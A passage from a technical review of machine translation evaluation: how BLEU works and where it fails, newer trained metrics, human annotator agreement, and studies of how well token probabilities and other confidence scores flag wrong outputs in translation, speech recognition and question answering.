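An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. BLEU measures what share of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference, for lengths 1 to 4. Let $c_s(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the output for sentence $s$, and $r_s(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference. The precision for length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_s \sum_g \min\bigl(c_s(g),\, r_s(g)\bigr)}{\sum_s \sum_g c_s(g)}$$

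Taking the minimum, known as clipping, stops an output from getting extra matches through repetition. For example, "the the the the" gets one match out of four against a reference with a single "the". Both sums run over every sentence in the test set before the division, so the test set has one precision for each n-gram length.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. With $c$ as the total length of the outputs and $r$ as the total length of the references,

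$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Suppose that the reference is "I will begin the meeting at noon" and the output is "I will start the meeting at noon":

| n-gram length | n-grams in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.857 |
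| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.250 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.489. The two sentences have the same length, so there is no penalty and BLEU is 48.9. The synonym prevents one of the seven single words from matching, but it prevents three of the four 4-grams from matching because they all contain "start".

Other outputs for the same reference show how little the score depends on meaning:

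| Output | Acceptable? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| I will start the meeting at noon | Yes | 48.9 |
| I will cancel the meeting at noon | No, the opposite meaning | 48.9 |
| I will begin the meeting | No, leaves out the time | 67.0 |
| I will start the meeting at midday | Yes | 0 |

"Start" and "cancel" get the same score because neither matches "begin", and BLEU gives no credit for similar meaning. Every n-gram in the incomplete sentence matches the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score. The last output uses two good synonyms, which leave it with no matching 4-gram. BLEU multiplies the n-gram precisions, so a 4-gram precision of zero makes the whole score zero.

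### Short sentences and smoothing

Short sentences often get a BLEU score of 0. If the reference is "I will begin" and the output is "I will start", the precisions are 2/3 for single words, 1/2 for pairs and 0 for the only triple. The output has no 4-grams. Its BLEU score is 0, the same as for an output that shares no words with the reference.

The problem disappears over a test set, where BLEU pools the n-gram counts of all the sentences. Pooling the two "start" sentences gives precisions of 8/10, 5/8, 2/6 and 1/4 and a BLEU of 45.2, whereas the average of their separate scores, 48.9 and 0, is 24.4. Averaging sentence BLEU therefore doesn't give the BLEU reported in published comparisons of systems.

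Researchers who score individual sentences avoid the zeros by smoothing the counts. Ott and colleagues add 1 to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length above 1. Exponential smoothing leaves non-zero counts alone and replaces the first zero match count with 1/2, the second with 1/4, and so on. The table also includes a five-word sentence, "I will start on Saturday", scored against "I will begin on Saturday".

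| Output length | No smoothing | Add one | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven words | 48.9 | 59.2 | 48.9 |
| Five words | 0 | 44.7 | 30.2 |
| Three words | 0 | 68.7 | 0, or 55.0 if the missing 4-grams are ignored |

All three outputs have the same harmless synonym in the same place. The seven-word output scores highest without smoothing, but the three-word output scores highest with add-one smoothing. This is because the three-word output has no 4-grams, so add-one smoothing gives it a 4-gram precision of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. Changing the smoothing can therefore change the measured correlation between confidence and sentence BLEU, especially on data with many short sentences. No smoothing method distinguishes "start" from "cancel", since both produce the same counts.

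### Settings that change the score

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) lists smoothing as one of several BLEU settings, along with the number of references, the maximum n-gram length and how the length penalty is computed when there are several references. The same English–Finnish system output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

BLEU also depends on how the text is split into tokens, and people split punctuation and compound words differently. Post scored the output of a single system with several common schemes in twelve language directions. The scores differed by about one point on average and by 1.8 points for German–English, which is more than the improvement many papers report for a new method. Many papers also didn't state which scheme they had used or whether scoring was case-sensitive. Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that handles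 the references itself and prints its settings next to the score.

For a single sentence, the same choices can matter more. Suppose a seven-word reference ends with "noon." and the output is identical except that it lacks the full stop. If the software splits the full stop off as its own token, all the output words match and the brevity penalty lowers BLEU to 86.7. If it leaves "noon." as one token, "noon" doesn't match it, and the same output scores 80.9.

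### Many sentences with one score

The counterpart of a good translation with a low score is a bad one with a decent score. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out in 2006 how many different sentences would receive the same BLEU. An output of $k$ tokens with $b$ matching pairs falls into $k - b$ pieces, and anyone can shuffle the pieces without losing a match. That gives at least

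$$(k - b)!$$

arrangements that score as well or better. The seven-word "start" sentence has three pieces, so "the meeting at noon start I will" also scores 48.9. Their own example is an 18-token sentence from a 2005 evaluation, about a prisoner on his way to Miami. It has ten matching pairs and so 40,320 arrangements. For some sentences from one of the best systems in that evaluation, the number exceeded $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing are free to vary as well. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" at no cost.

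No sensible system would produce these artificial sentences, but the same evaluation contained real cases. In one, two systems translated a sentence about an Iranian minister's refusal to attend a conference. Their outputs had similar numbers of matches, with 15 matching triples each. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each output kept, giving the first 3 and 2 out of 5 and the second 5 and 4. The second output said "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and BLEU does not count that as a match.

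The problem also affected whole systems. In the Arabic–English part of the evaluation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. It was the only entry in which English speakers had helped to choose and edit the translations. Across all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how well the translations preserved meaning, and 87% after Callison-Burch and colleagues removed that entry. In a second test, they compared Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system they had deliberately weakened by training it on 1/64 of the data. The weakened system had a slightly higher BLEU score, but judges of 300 sentences rated Systran far better than its score implied. They concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing very different ones.

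### 284 correlations

Reiter's (2018) *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* is a systematic review of the kind that is standard in medicine. It treats BLEU as a surrogate endpoint, like the amount of virus in the blood when judging an AIDS drug. A surrogate is useful only if studies show that it predicts the outcome people care about. Reiter searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations in 34 papers. The review uses a German medical institute's thresholds, which class a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as too weak for a surrogate.

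For machine translation, most correlations between BLEU and human evaluations were medium or high across whole systems, but they were low across individual texts. For programs that write text from data, they were poor at both levels. Reiter therefore supports BLEU as a quick diagnostic for developing translation systems, but finds no support for using it to judge individual texts.

Even the system-level correlation between BLEU and human judgments varied widely. In ten annual evaluations of systems translating news between German and English, from 2007 to 2016, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German into English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English into German. Almost none of the studies checked BLEU against a practical outcome, such as whether readers could do a task with the text, so the human judgments were mostly ratings collected in artificial settings.

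BLEU compares systems more reliably when it is averaged over many sentences. Suppose that chance differences in wording move a sentence's BLEU up or down by about 20 points, and that one system is truly 2 points better than another. A single sentence is too noisy to reveal the difference. Averaging over 2,500 sentences reduces the noise to $20/\sqrt{2500} = 0.4$ points for each system, which is small enough to detect it. But averaging removes only errors that vary at random from sentence to sentence. If every sentence from a rule-based system is worded a little unlike the references, as Systran's probably were, the error has the same sign each time and averaging doesn't remove it.

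### Two French renderings of one question

The plot of log-probability against BLEU that led Ott and colleagues to the copied sentences also contains a clear case of the wording problem. For the source sentence "Should this election be decided two months after we stopped voting?", the model produced one cluster of samples close to the reference and another with a different noun. Both clusters had fairly high log-probabilities, and Ott and colleagues judged both valid.

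| Text | French |
|---|---|
| Reference | "Cette élection devrait-elle être décidé deux mois après que le vote est terminé ?" |
| Sample with high BLEU | "Cette élection devrait-elle être décidée deux mois après l'arrêt du scrutin ?" |
| Sample with low BLEU | "Ce choix devrait-il être décidé deux mois après la fin du vote ?" |

The last sample refers to the election with the masculine noun "choix" (choice) instead of the feminine "élection". The pronoun and the participle have to agree with the noun, so this one synonym changes several other words, and many n-grams no longer match the reference. English has little agreement of this kind, so a synonym can lower the score more in French, German or Arabic than in English.

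The scores in this example also depend on a spelling mistake in the reference, which has the masculine "décidé" after a feminine noun. With add-one smoothing and hyphenated words kept whole, the two samples score 33.5 and 34.3 against the reference as printed, but 56.2 and 18.6 against the correct spelling, "décidée". That one letter changes the gap between the samples from less than 1 point to almost 40, and the gap that Ott and colleagues describe fits the corrected spelling.

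More references help because they cover more of the valid translations. For 500 English–French sentences, the test-set BLEU of the same beam-search output was 41.6 against the single official reference and 81.5 against ten. But few test sets have even two references per sentence, and ten translators still cover only a small part of the possible wordings of a long sentence.

### When confidence and BLEU disagree

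On Ott and colleagues' plot, copies of the English source look much like the samples with "choix" because both have high model probability and low BLEU. The model's confidence is justified for the samples with "choix", which are good translations that BLEU scores too low, but not for the copies, which aren't translations at all. Someone has to read the outputs to tell the two cases apart.

The same ambiguity affects correlations. Let $\rho_{CQ}$ be the correlation between a confidence score and the true quality of translations, and $\rho_{BQ}$ the correlation between sentence BLEU and true quality. If the other influences on the two scores are unrelated, the correlation that a researcher observes between confidence and BLEU is

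$$\rho_{CB} = \rho_{CQ} \times \rho_{BQ}$$

An excellent confidence score with $\rho_{CQ} = 0.9$, tested against a BLEU with $\rho_{BQ} = 0.3$, gives a correlation of 0.27. So does a poor confidence score with $\rho_{CQ} = 0.3$, tested against an excellent quality measure whose correlation with quality is 0.9. A weak correlation between token probabilities and sentence BLEU therefore does not prove that the probabilities are uninformative.

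A strong correlation between token probability and BLEU can also mislead, because factors other than quality often affect both scores. Common wording tends to have high token probabilities and is also more likely to match the reference translation, while a rare but correct phrase lowers both scores. This raises the correlation for reasons unrelated to quality. Grouping many outputs, as Kumar and Sarawagi do when they compare expected with actual BLEU, reduces the random variation in BLEU but does not remove this bias.

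### Metrics trained on human ratings

Newer metrics are designed to compare meanings instead of strings. BERTScore and YiSi-1 use a pretrained language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then match each output token with the most similar reference token, so "start" should get most of the credit for "begin". COMET-22 encodes the source, the output and the reference, and is trained to predict the scores that people gave to translations in earlier evaluations. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, which starts from Gemma 3, a multilingual language model, and is trained on ratings from years of public evaluations.

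For a long time these trained metrics were clearly ahead. The 2025 evaluation at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, gave a surprising result for individual segments. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) took pairs of translations of the same source and checked whether each metric agreed with a human annotator on which was better or whether they were equal. They measured agreement differently for whole systems, so the two columns below are on different scales.

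| Metric | What it compares | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Token meanings, untrained on ratings | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Runs of characters | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Runs of words | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a score | Source and output only | 0.489 | 0.849 |

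Averaged over 14 language pairs, BLEU did slightly better on single segments than two metrics built to replace it, but all the figures are low. One control model was given only the source text, so it scored every translation of that text the same and could agree with the annotator only on pairs of translations that the annotator had scored equally. It reached 0.193, which suggests that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. Guessing the order of every pair at random would then be right about 40% of the time. Another control, given only the translation, reached 0.494, and BLEU's 0.543 is modestly higher.

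Lavie and colleagues have no firm explanation for the ranking. They note that the source texts were deliberately hard, the languages were more varied than before, and the segments were more like paragraphs than sentences. The longer segments probably help BLEU, because a paragraph has many 4-grams and seldom scores zero. The result is therefore weak evidence for using BLEU on one short sentence.

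Some of the trained metrics were also less accurate because developers had tuned several of the translation systems to score well on metrics of this kind. When the organisers left those systems out, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. BLEU, however, depends heavily on the reference, and its system-level agreement was 0.151 lower in language pairs where annotators had ranked the human reference poorly. In English–Chinese, for example, the reference ranked only 11th to 13th among 19 competitors.

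For confidence scores, the most useful test of a metric is whether it can detect very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as a failure if an annotator scored it below 10 out of 100, and for each metric they used the threshold that detected failures best. F1 combines the share of failures found with the share of flagged translations that were failures. In English–Serbian, where some systems had written in the wrong alphabet, a second annotator reached an F1 score of 86%, COMET-22 reached 42% and BLEU reached 18%. A confidence score that caught most of these failures would look bad if it were evaluated against BLEU.

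The 2026 evaluation changed its method again. WMT (2026) kept BLEU on its list of planned baselines, but any references it supplied were machine translations that people had edited, or that software had selected and reviewed. Such references may favour systems similar to those that produced them. Segments again contained several sentences, whereas up to 2024 each had been a single sentence. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, reports that the statistic for single segments is now a correlation between differences in scores, so the 2025 and 2026 figures aren't comparable. The organisers' findings, listed by the website Machine Translate, are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so the weak results of general-purpose language models in 2025 may already be out of date.

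### How far annotators agree

These comparisons test every metric against the judgments of human annotators, who work in one of two main ways. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), they mark each error, name its type and grade it major or minor, and a formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Using "start" in place of "begin" would lose no points, while using "cancel" would count as a major mistranslation. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), they mark major and minor errors without naming the type, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

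The 2026 evaluation used a form of ESA in which annotators saw three systems' outputs side by side. According to *In the Blind* (2026), which recomputed the figures from the published data, the evaluation contains 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major. Only 19.2% of the segment-system combinations had more than one annotation, so most single-segment scores come from one annotator.

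One reading is a shaky standard. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if scores were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In the 2025 WMT data, agreement between human annotators fell below this threshold for nearly all language pairs and kinds of text. The same was true of a separate set of web pages in 70 language pairs, where agreement was close to zero or negative for English–Hindi and English–Thai. Almaghout and colleagues note that 0.667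 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

Annotators also disagreed about where the errors were. When the researchers counted two marked errors as the same if they overlapped by at least one character, the F1 score between two annotators was 0.51 on data from 2023 and 0.45 on data from 2025. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones. Whether a segment has any error matters most for a confidence score, and the F1 score for that judgment was 0.10 on the 2023 data and 0.47 on the 2025 data. The 2023 segments averaged 144 words for English–German, and an annotator can nearly always find something to mark in a text that long.

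Language models could supply more annotations cheaply. Almaghout and colleagues gave four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, much the same guidelines as the human annotators. On the 2025 data, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human annotators significantly better than they agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. On the 70 language pairs from the web, it was better in 25 and worse in 7. Much of that advantage came from pairs without English, where the humans agreed very little with each other, so it is weak evidence that the model annotates well.

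The clearest failure was in English–Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, a different variety, which the instructions said to score 0. The human annotators followed this rule, with an alpha above 0.90. The models were given the same rule but scored the translations high for accuracy, and their agreement with the humans was negative. Newer models may follow the rule better, but this case shows that four models can share a mistake. *Hy-MT3* reports that its rubric-based automatic scorer was far more consistent than individual human annotators. Consistency makes a scorer easier to test against, but its scores can still be wrong.

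Disagreement between annotators also limits how strongly any confidence score can correlate with their scores. If two annotators' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, a confidence score that tracked true quality perfectly would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with one annotator's scores. The correlation would be 0.82 with the average of two annotators and 0.89 with the average of four. If the annotators share a bias, such as a preference for literal translations, their errors aren't independent and adding more annotators helps less.

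## How well token scores rank individual outputs

Researchers can test confidence scores on individual outputs without relying on BLEU by using human ratings or tasks with only one right answer. The test has to measure discrimination, because a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If a system produces 1,000 outputs, gets 800 of them right and gives every one a confidence of 0.8, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Someone with time to check 500 of the outputs can only choose them at random, and will find about 100 of the 200 mistakes.

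Another system also gets 800 right, but gives half of its outputs a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. If both figures are accurate, the ECE is still zero. The less confident half contains 175 of the 200 mistakes, so checking only that half finds most of them. The AUROC is 0.73. A calibrated score helps identify which outputs are wrong only to the extent that it varies between them.

A score can also rank outputs perfectly but still be badly calibrated. If every right output scores 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, the ECE is 0.78, but a threshold of 0.015 separates them without error.

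### What an AUROC or a correlation is worth for one decision

An AUROC describes pairs of outputs, but a user has to decide about one output at a time. The table shows what an AUROC means in practice for a system that gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right, when a person checks the 200 with the lowest scores. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Mistakes among the 200 checked | Chance that a checked output is wrong | Chance that an unchecked output is wrong |
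|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.63 | 63 | 32% | 17% |
| 0.78 | 97 | 48% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 133 | 67% | 8% |

With an AUROC of 0.78, the checker finds about half of the mistakes, and about half of the outputs they review are correct. Selecting outputs by score more than doubles the proportion of mistakes among those reviewed, which saves a lot of work over thousands of outputs. For a single output, the score changes the chance of a mistake from 20% to 48% if the output is selected for review, or to 13% if it is not, and neither figure is close to certainty.

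For graded quality, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation $r$. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that the score puts two randomly chosen outputs in the right order is

$$\Pr(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If token scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the higher-scored of two randomly chosen outputs also has the higher rating 56% of the time when $r$ is 0.2, 67% when it is 0.5 and 75% when it is 0.7. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Knowing an output's score also narrows the range of plausible ratings for it to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times the original width, a reduction of only 13% at a correlation of 0.5 and 29% at 0.7. Real ratings often bunch near the top of the scale, so these figures are a rough guide.

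### Six language pairs with human ratings

The strongest evidence for token scores in translation comes from Fomicheva and colleagues, who tested how well the scores predict the quality of an output without a reference, a task called quality estimation. They trained translation systems for six language pairs and translated sentences from Wikipedia. For each pair, six professional translators rated 1,000 test translations from 0 to 100, and the researchers correlated each score with the average rating.

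The simplest score was the mean log-probability of the translation's tokens. The researchers also computed it with Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs the same text through the model many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. Every run is a teacher-forced pass over a fixed translation $y$, so the model doesn't have to translate again. The score is the average over $N$ passes:

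$$\text{D-TP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_{\hat{\theta}_n}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_n$ stands for the model's weights with the $n$th random part removed. Each reduced network acts as a slightly different model. The reduced networks should agree where the training data firmly determined the answer. Elsewhere, some of them give the translation a low probability, which lowers the average. Fomicheva and colleagues removed 30% at a time and used 30 passes, although going beyond 10 improved the results very little.

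| Language pair | Training pairs | Middle half of ratings | Mean log-probability | With dropout | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 3.9 million | 50.1 to 92.3 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Estonian–English | 880,000 | 40.5 to 89.3 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Nepali–English | 564,000 | 23.3 to 49.0 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala–English | 647,000 | 26.0 to 77.7 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
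| English–Chinese | 22.6 million | 58.7 to 79.0 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| English–German | 23.7 million | 80.7 to 92.7 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.273 |

The last three columns are correlations with the human ratings, and the last is for a neural network trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair. Dropout improved on the plain score in every pair, and in four of the six it came close to the trained network or beat it without using any ratings. The variance between passes correlated much more weakly, at 0.16 to 0.36, because it doesn't reflect how probable the translation is.

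By the formula above, a correlation of 0.647 means that the plain score orders two Romanian–English translations correctly about 72% of the time. For English–German, the figure is 57%. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the German translations varying little in quality, since most were good. For example, suppose a score equals true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20. If quality also has a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. If quality has a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation is 0.24.

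The ratings were also less precise relative to the differences between translations. Two translators' ratings of the same English–German translation differed by 13.7 points on average, while the middle half of all ratings for that language pair spans only 12 points. Averaging six ratings reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The spread of translation quality can't fully explain the differences in correlation. Sinhala–English ratings varied more than Romanian–English ratings, yet their correlation with token scores was much lower. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the larger network used for Sinhala and Nepali, together with the small amount of training data, made the probabilities less reliable. Token scores help users least when the system is good, since the few bad translations are hard to find among many good ones with similar scores.

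Of two Estonian–English translations, the worse one had a slightly higher mean log-probability. The first scored −0.50 (a geometric mean probability of 0.61), and translators rated it 62, meaning understandable. The second scored −0.48 (0.62), and they rated it 1, meaning simply wrong. In the second, the very high probabilities of common function words offset the low probabilities of the content words. The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities measures this unevenness. It correlated more strongly with the ratings than the mean did for the two language pairs translated from English and for Sinhala–English, but less strongly for the other three.

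The plain score also barely changed on unfamiliar text. Fomicheva and colleagues picked the 500 Estonian sentences least like the system's training data. The translations of these sentences had an average log-probability of −0.445 per token, almost the same as the −0.440 for text like the training data. With dropout, the averages were −0.685 for the unfamiliar text and −0.592 for the familiar text, a statistically significant difference.

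A model that translates better doesn't necessarily have token scores that rank its translations better. On 400 Estonian sentences, translating by random sampling instead of beam search lowered the average rating from 58.9 to 42.0 but raised the correlation between scores and ratings from 0.482 to 0.533. Spread may again explain part of this, if sampling produces more translations of widely varying quality. Averaging the predictions of four separately trained models raised the rating to 61.2 and the correlation to 0.538. In another test, which trained one model for 60 passes over the data, translation quality levelled off while the correlation got worse, so a team that retrains its system has to test its confidence score again.

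### Errors in the least confident fifth

In *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Niehues and Pham (2019) measured the share of all errors that fell in the least confident 10% or 20% of the output, for both speech recognition and translation. This is closer to the work of someone checking the output for errors.

Token scores are well suited to speech recognition because a recording has essentially one correct transcript. In one study, researchers trained transformers with 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers on more than 300 hours of telephone conversations. When they ranked the words in the 24-layer model's own transcripts by the probabilities it gave them, the lowest 20% contained 55% of the errors, compared with about 20% for a random selection of the same size.

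Niehues and Pham raised this to 61% with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on the decoder's internal states from the training data, then computed the token probabilities from the reconstructed states. The autoencoder reconstructs states well if they resemble those it was trained on. Otherwise the reconstruction loses information, and the probability of the chosen token tends to fall.

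They also had each model score the other models' transcripts by teacher forcing. The least confident 20% of words contained 44% of the 4-layer model's errors when ranked by its own probabilities, and 55% when ranked by the 24-layer model's. A stronger model can therefore be better at finding a weaker model's errors than the weaker model itself. The 24-layer model was slightly better at finding errors in the 8- and 12-layer models' transcripts (57% and 58%) than in its own, which fits the idea that a model is most sure about some of its own mistakes.

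The translation test used 1,177 German–English sentence pairs, of which 40% contained mistranslated words. Each sentence's score was its lowest token probability. The lowest-scoring 20% of sentences contained 33% of those with mistranslated words, and adding the autoencoder raised this only to 34%. The 20% ranked lowest by BEER, an automatic metric that compares the output with a reference translation, contained 25%, barely better than the 20% expected by chance.

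Part of the difference between the two tasks comes from the share of faulty sentences. When 40% are faulty, flagging 20% of the data can catch at most half of them, even with a perfect score. The flagged sentences were still worth checking, since about 156 of the 235 (66%) were faulty. But about 314 of the 942 unflagged sentences were also faulty, so a translation that passed had a 33% chance of containing an error, compared with 40% for a sentence picked at random.

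### Translations that could go out unchecked

A company that wants to publish translations without a human check cares about the highest-ranked ones. It can decide how many bad translations it will tolerate, then work out how many translations it can release within that limit. Chelba, Kazawa and colleagues (2020), in *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested this at Google with a strong English–Spanish system and sentences from web pages that users had asked to translate. Annotators labelled each translation "good" or "needs work".

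The researchers measured precision, the share of released translations that are good, and recall, the share of all good translations that the system releases. They fixed precision at a required level and reported recall, using 1,200 sentences for development and another 1,200 for the final test.

| Who labelled | Required precision | Score | Recall, development set | Recall, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
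| Non-expert bilinguals | 0.95 | Mean log-probability | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Non-expert bilinguals | 0.95 | Trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Professional translators | 0.90 | Mean log-probability | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Professional translators | 0.90 | Trained classifier | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The classifier was trained on 12,000 labelled translations and used the translation model's internal states as well as its token probabilities. The professionals labelled 59% of the test translations as good, so a recall of 0.08 means that a user relying on the mean log-probability could release about 63 of the 1,200 translations (5%) without a check. With the classifier, the user could release about 16%.

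The two results for the non-experts' labels, 0.06 and 0.42, come from samples of the same size and source. They can differ this much because the non-experts called 89% of the translations good, so a precision of 0.95 requires the released translations to have less than half the usual error rate. A few bad translations with very high scores can make that impossible except at an extreme threshold. A company that tested the score only on the second sample would conclude that it could release about 39% of its translations, compared with 6% from the first.

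The result also depends on who judges the translations. For a sample of 180 English sentences translated into German, the non-experts accepted 97.8% of the translations and the professionals accepted 56.7%. If the company used the non-experts' standard, it could release every translation with a precision of 0.978 and wouldn't need a confidence score, but it would need a very good one if it used the professionals' standard.

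Chelba and colleagues added Monte Carlo dropout to their classifier and found little benefit. With the non-experts' labels, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.59 on the development set but fell from 0.57 to 0.43 on the test set. With the professionals' labels, it rose from 0.20 to 0.27 on the development set and from 0.25 to 0.26 on the test set. This doesn't contradict Fomicheva and colleagues, who compared dropout with the plain mean log-probability, whereas this classifier already had access to the model's internal states, which may contain much of the same information. The samples were also too small to detect a modest improvement.

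### Factual questions with one answer, several answers or no clear meaning

Research on current language models mostly uses questions whose answers are easier to grade than translations. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many confidence methods, and the best methods differ between them.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (*The Origins of Stochasticity*, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models, using trivia questions, grade-school mathematics and programming problems. They class sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy as single-pass methods, which need only one output. Two methods that measure agreement among several sampled answers, Deg and EigV, did best overall. The ranking changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models tended to have lower uncertainty by every method, so a threshold that works for one model probably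 won't carry over to a larger one.

*Why Don't You Know?* varied the reason for the uncertainty while keeping the subject and length of the answers similar. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 539 questions:

- One version has a single correct answer, so mistakes come from what the model doesn't know.
- Another version has several correct answers and asks for any one of them, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
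- The third leaves out a necessary detail, such as which building the question is about, and the right response is to ask for it.

Five instruction-tuned models answered each question in one sentence. The table gives the AUROC of the sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities.

| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three versions |
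|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

When a question has several correct answers, the model splits its probability among them, as it does among the possible wordings of a translation, so a good answer can score as low as a guess. This problem was worst in the two strongest models. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may know only one of the answers and give it consistently, while a larger model knows several, which can make its token scores less useful.

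Unclear questions have the opposite effect. The models produced a clarifying question in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. Otherwise they fluently answered one interpretation of the question, and these answers looked less uncertain than ordinary wrong answers. No measure based on token probabilities can reliably detect a misunderstanding when the answer would have been a good one to a different question.

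The benchmark's main metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as the user discards the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over the five models, the ratio for sequence probability was 0.580 on questions with one correct answer and 0.415 on the full mixture. The ratio fell from 0.556 to 0.372 for perplexity and from 0.593 to 0.401 for mean token entropy.

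Methods that need more computation did little better on the mixture, where the best of the 16 had a ratio of 0.426. The two agreement methods that did best for Ou and colleagues had ratios of 0.336 and 0.392, below the plain sequence probability. One likely reason for the different results is that comparing several answers is more informative in mathematics and programming, where wordings and reasoning steps vary much more than in a one-sentence answer.

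The best result came from asking GPT-4.1 to state the probability that its answer was correct. On questions with one correct answer, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the sequence probability. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those 539 questions wrong, so both figures depend on a small number of mistakes. On questions with several correct answers, both measures had an AUROC of 0.63.

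### Probabilities near 1 after instruction tuning

Multiple-choice questions seem to be the ideal case for token scores. The answer is a single letter, it has no synonyms, and the probabilities of the four letters are easy to compare. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested this on open models from six developers. Most of the model families included a base model and an instruction-tuned version, and some had a version trained to reason at length before answering. (The Müller who studied label smoothing belongs to a different team.)

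The models answered 25,316 questions from four sets, ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science. The researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. The rescaling matters when comparing base and instruction-tuned models. With the prompt they used, the instruction-tuned models gave the four letters 99% of their probability on average, while the base models gave them only 24% and spread the rest over tokens that weren't valid answers.

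In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter, whether or not it was correct. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. Confidence is then close to 1 for almost every question, so a user who sets a threshold of 0.9 will accept nearly every answer.

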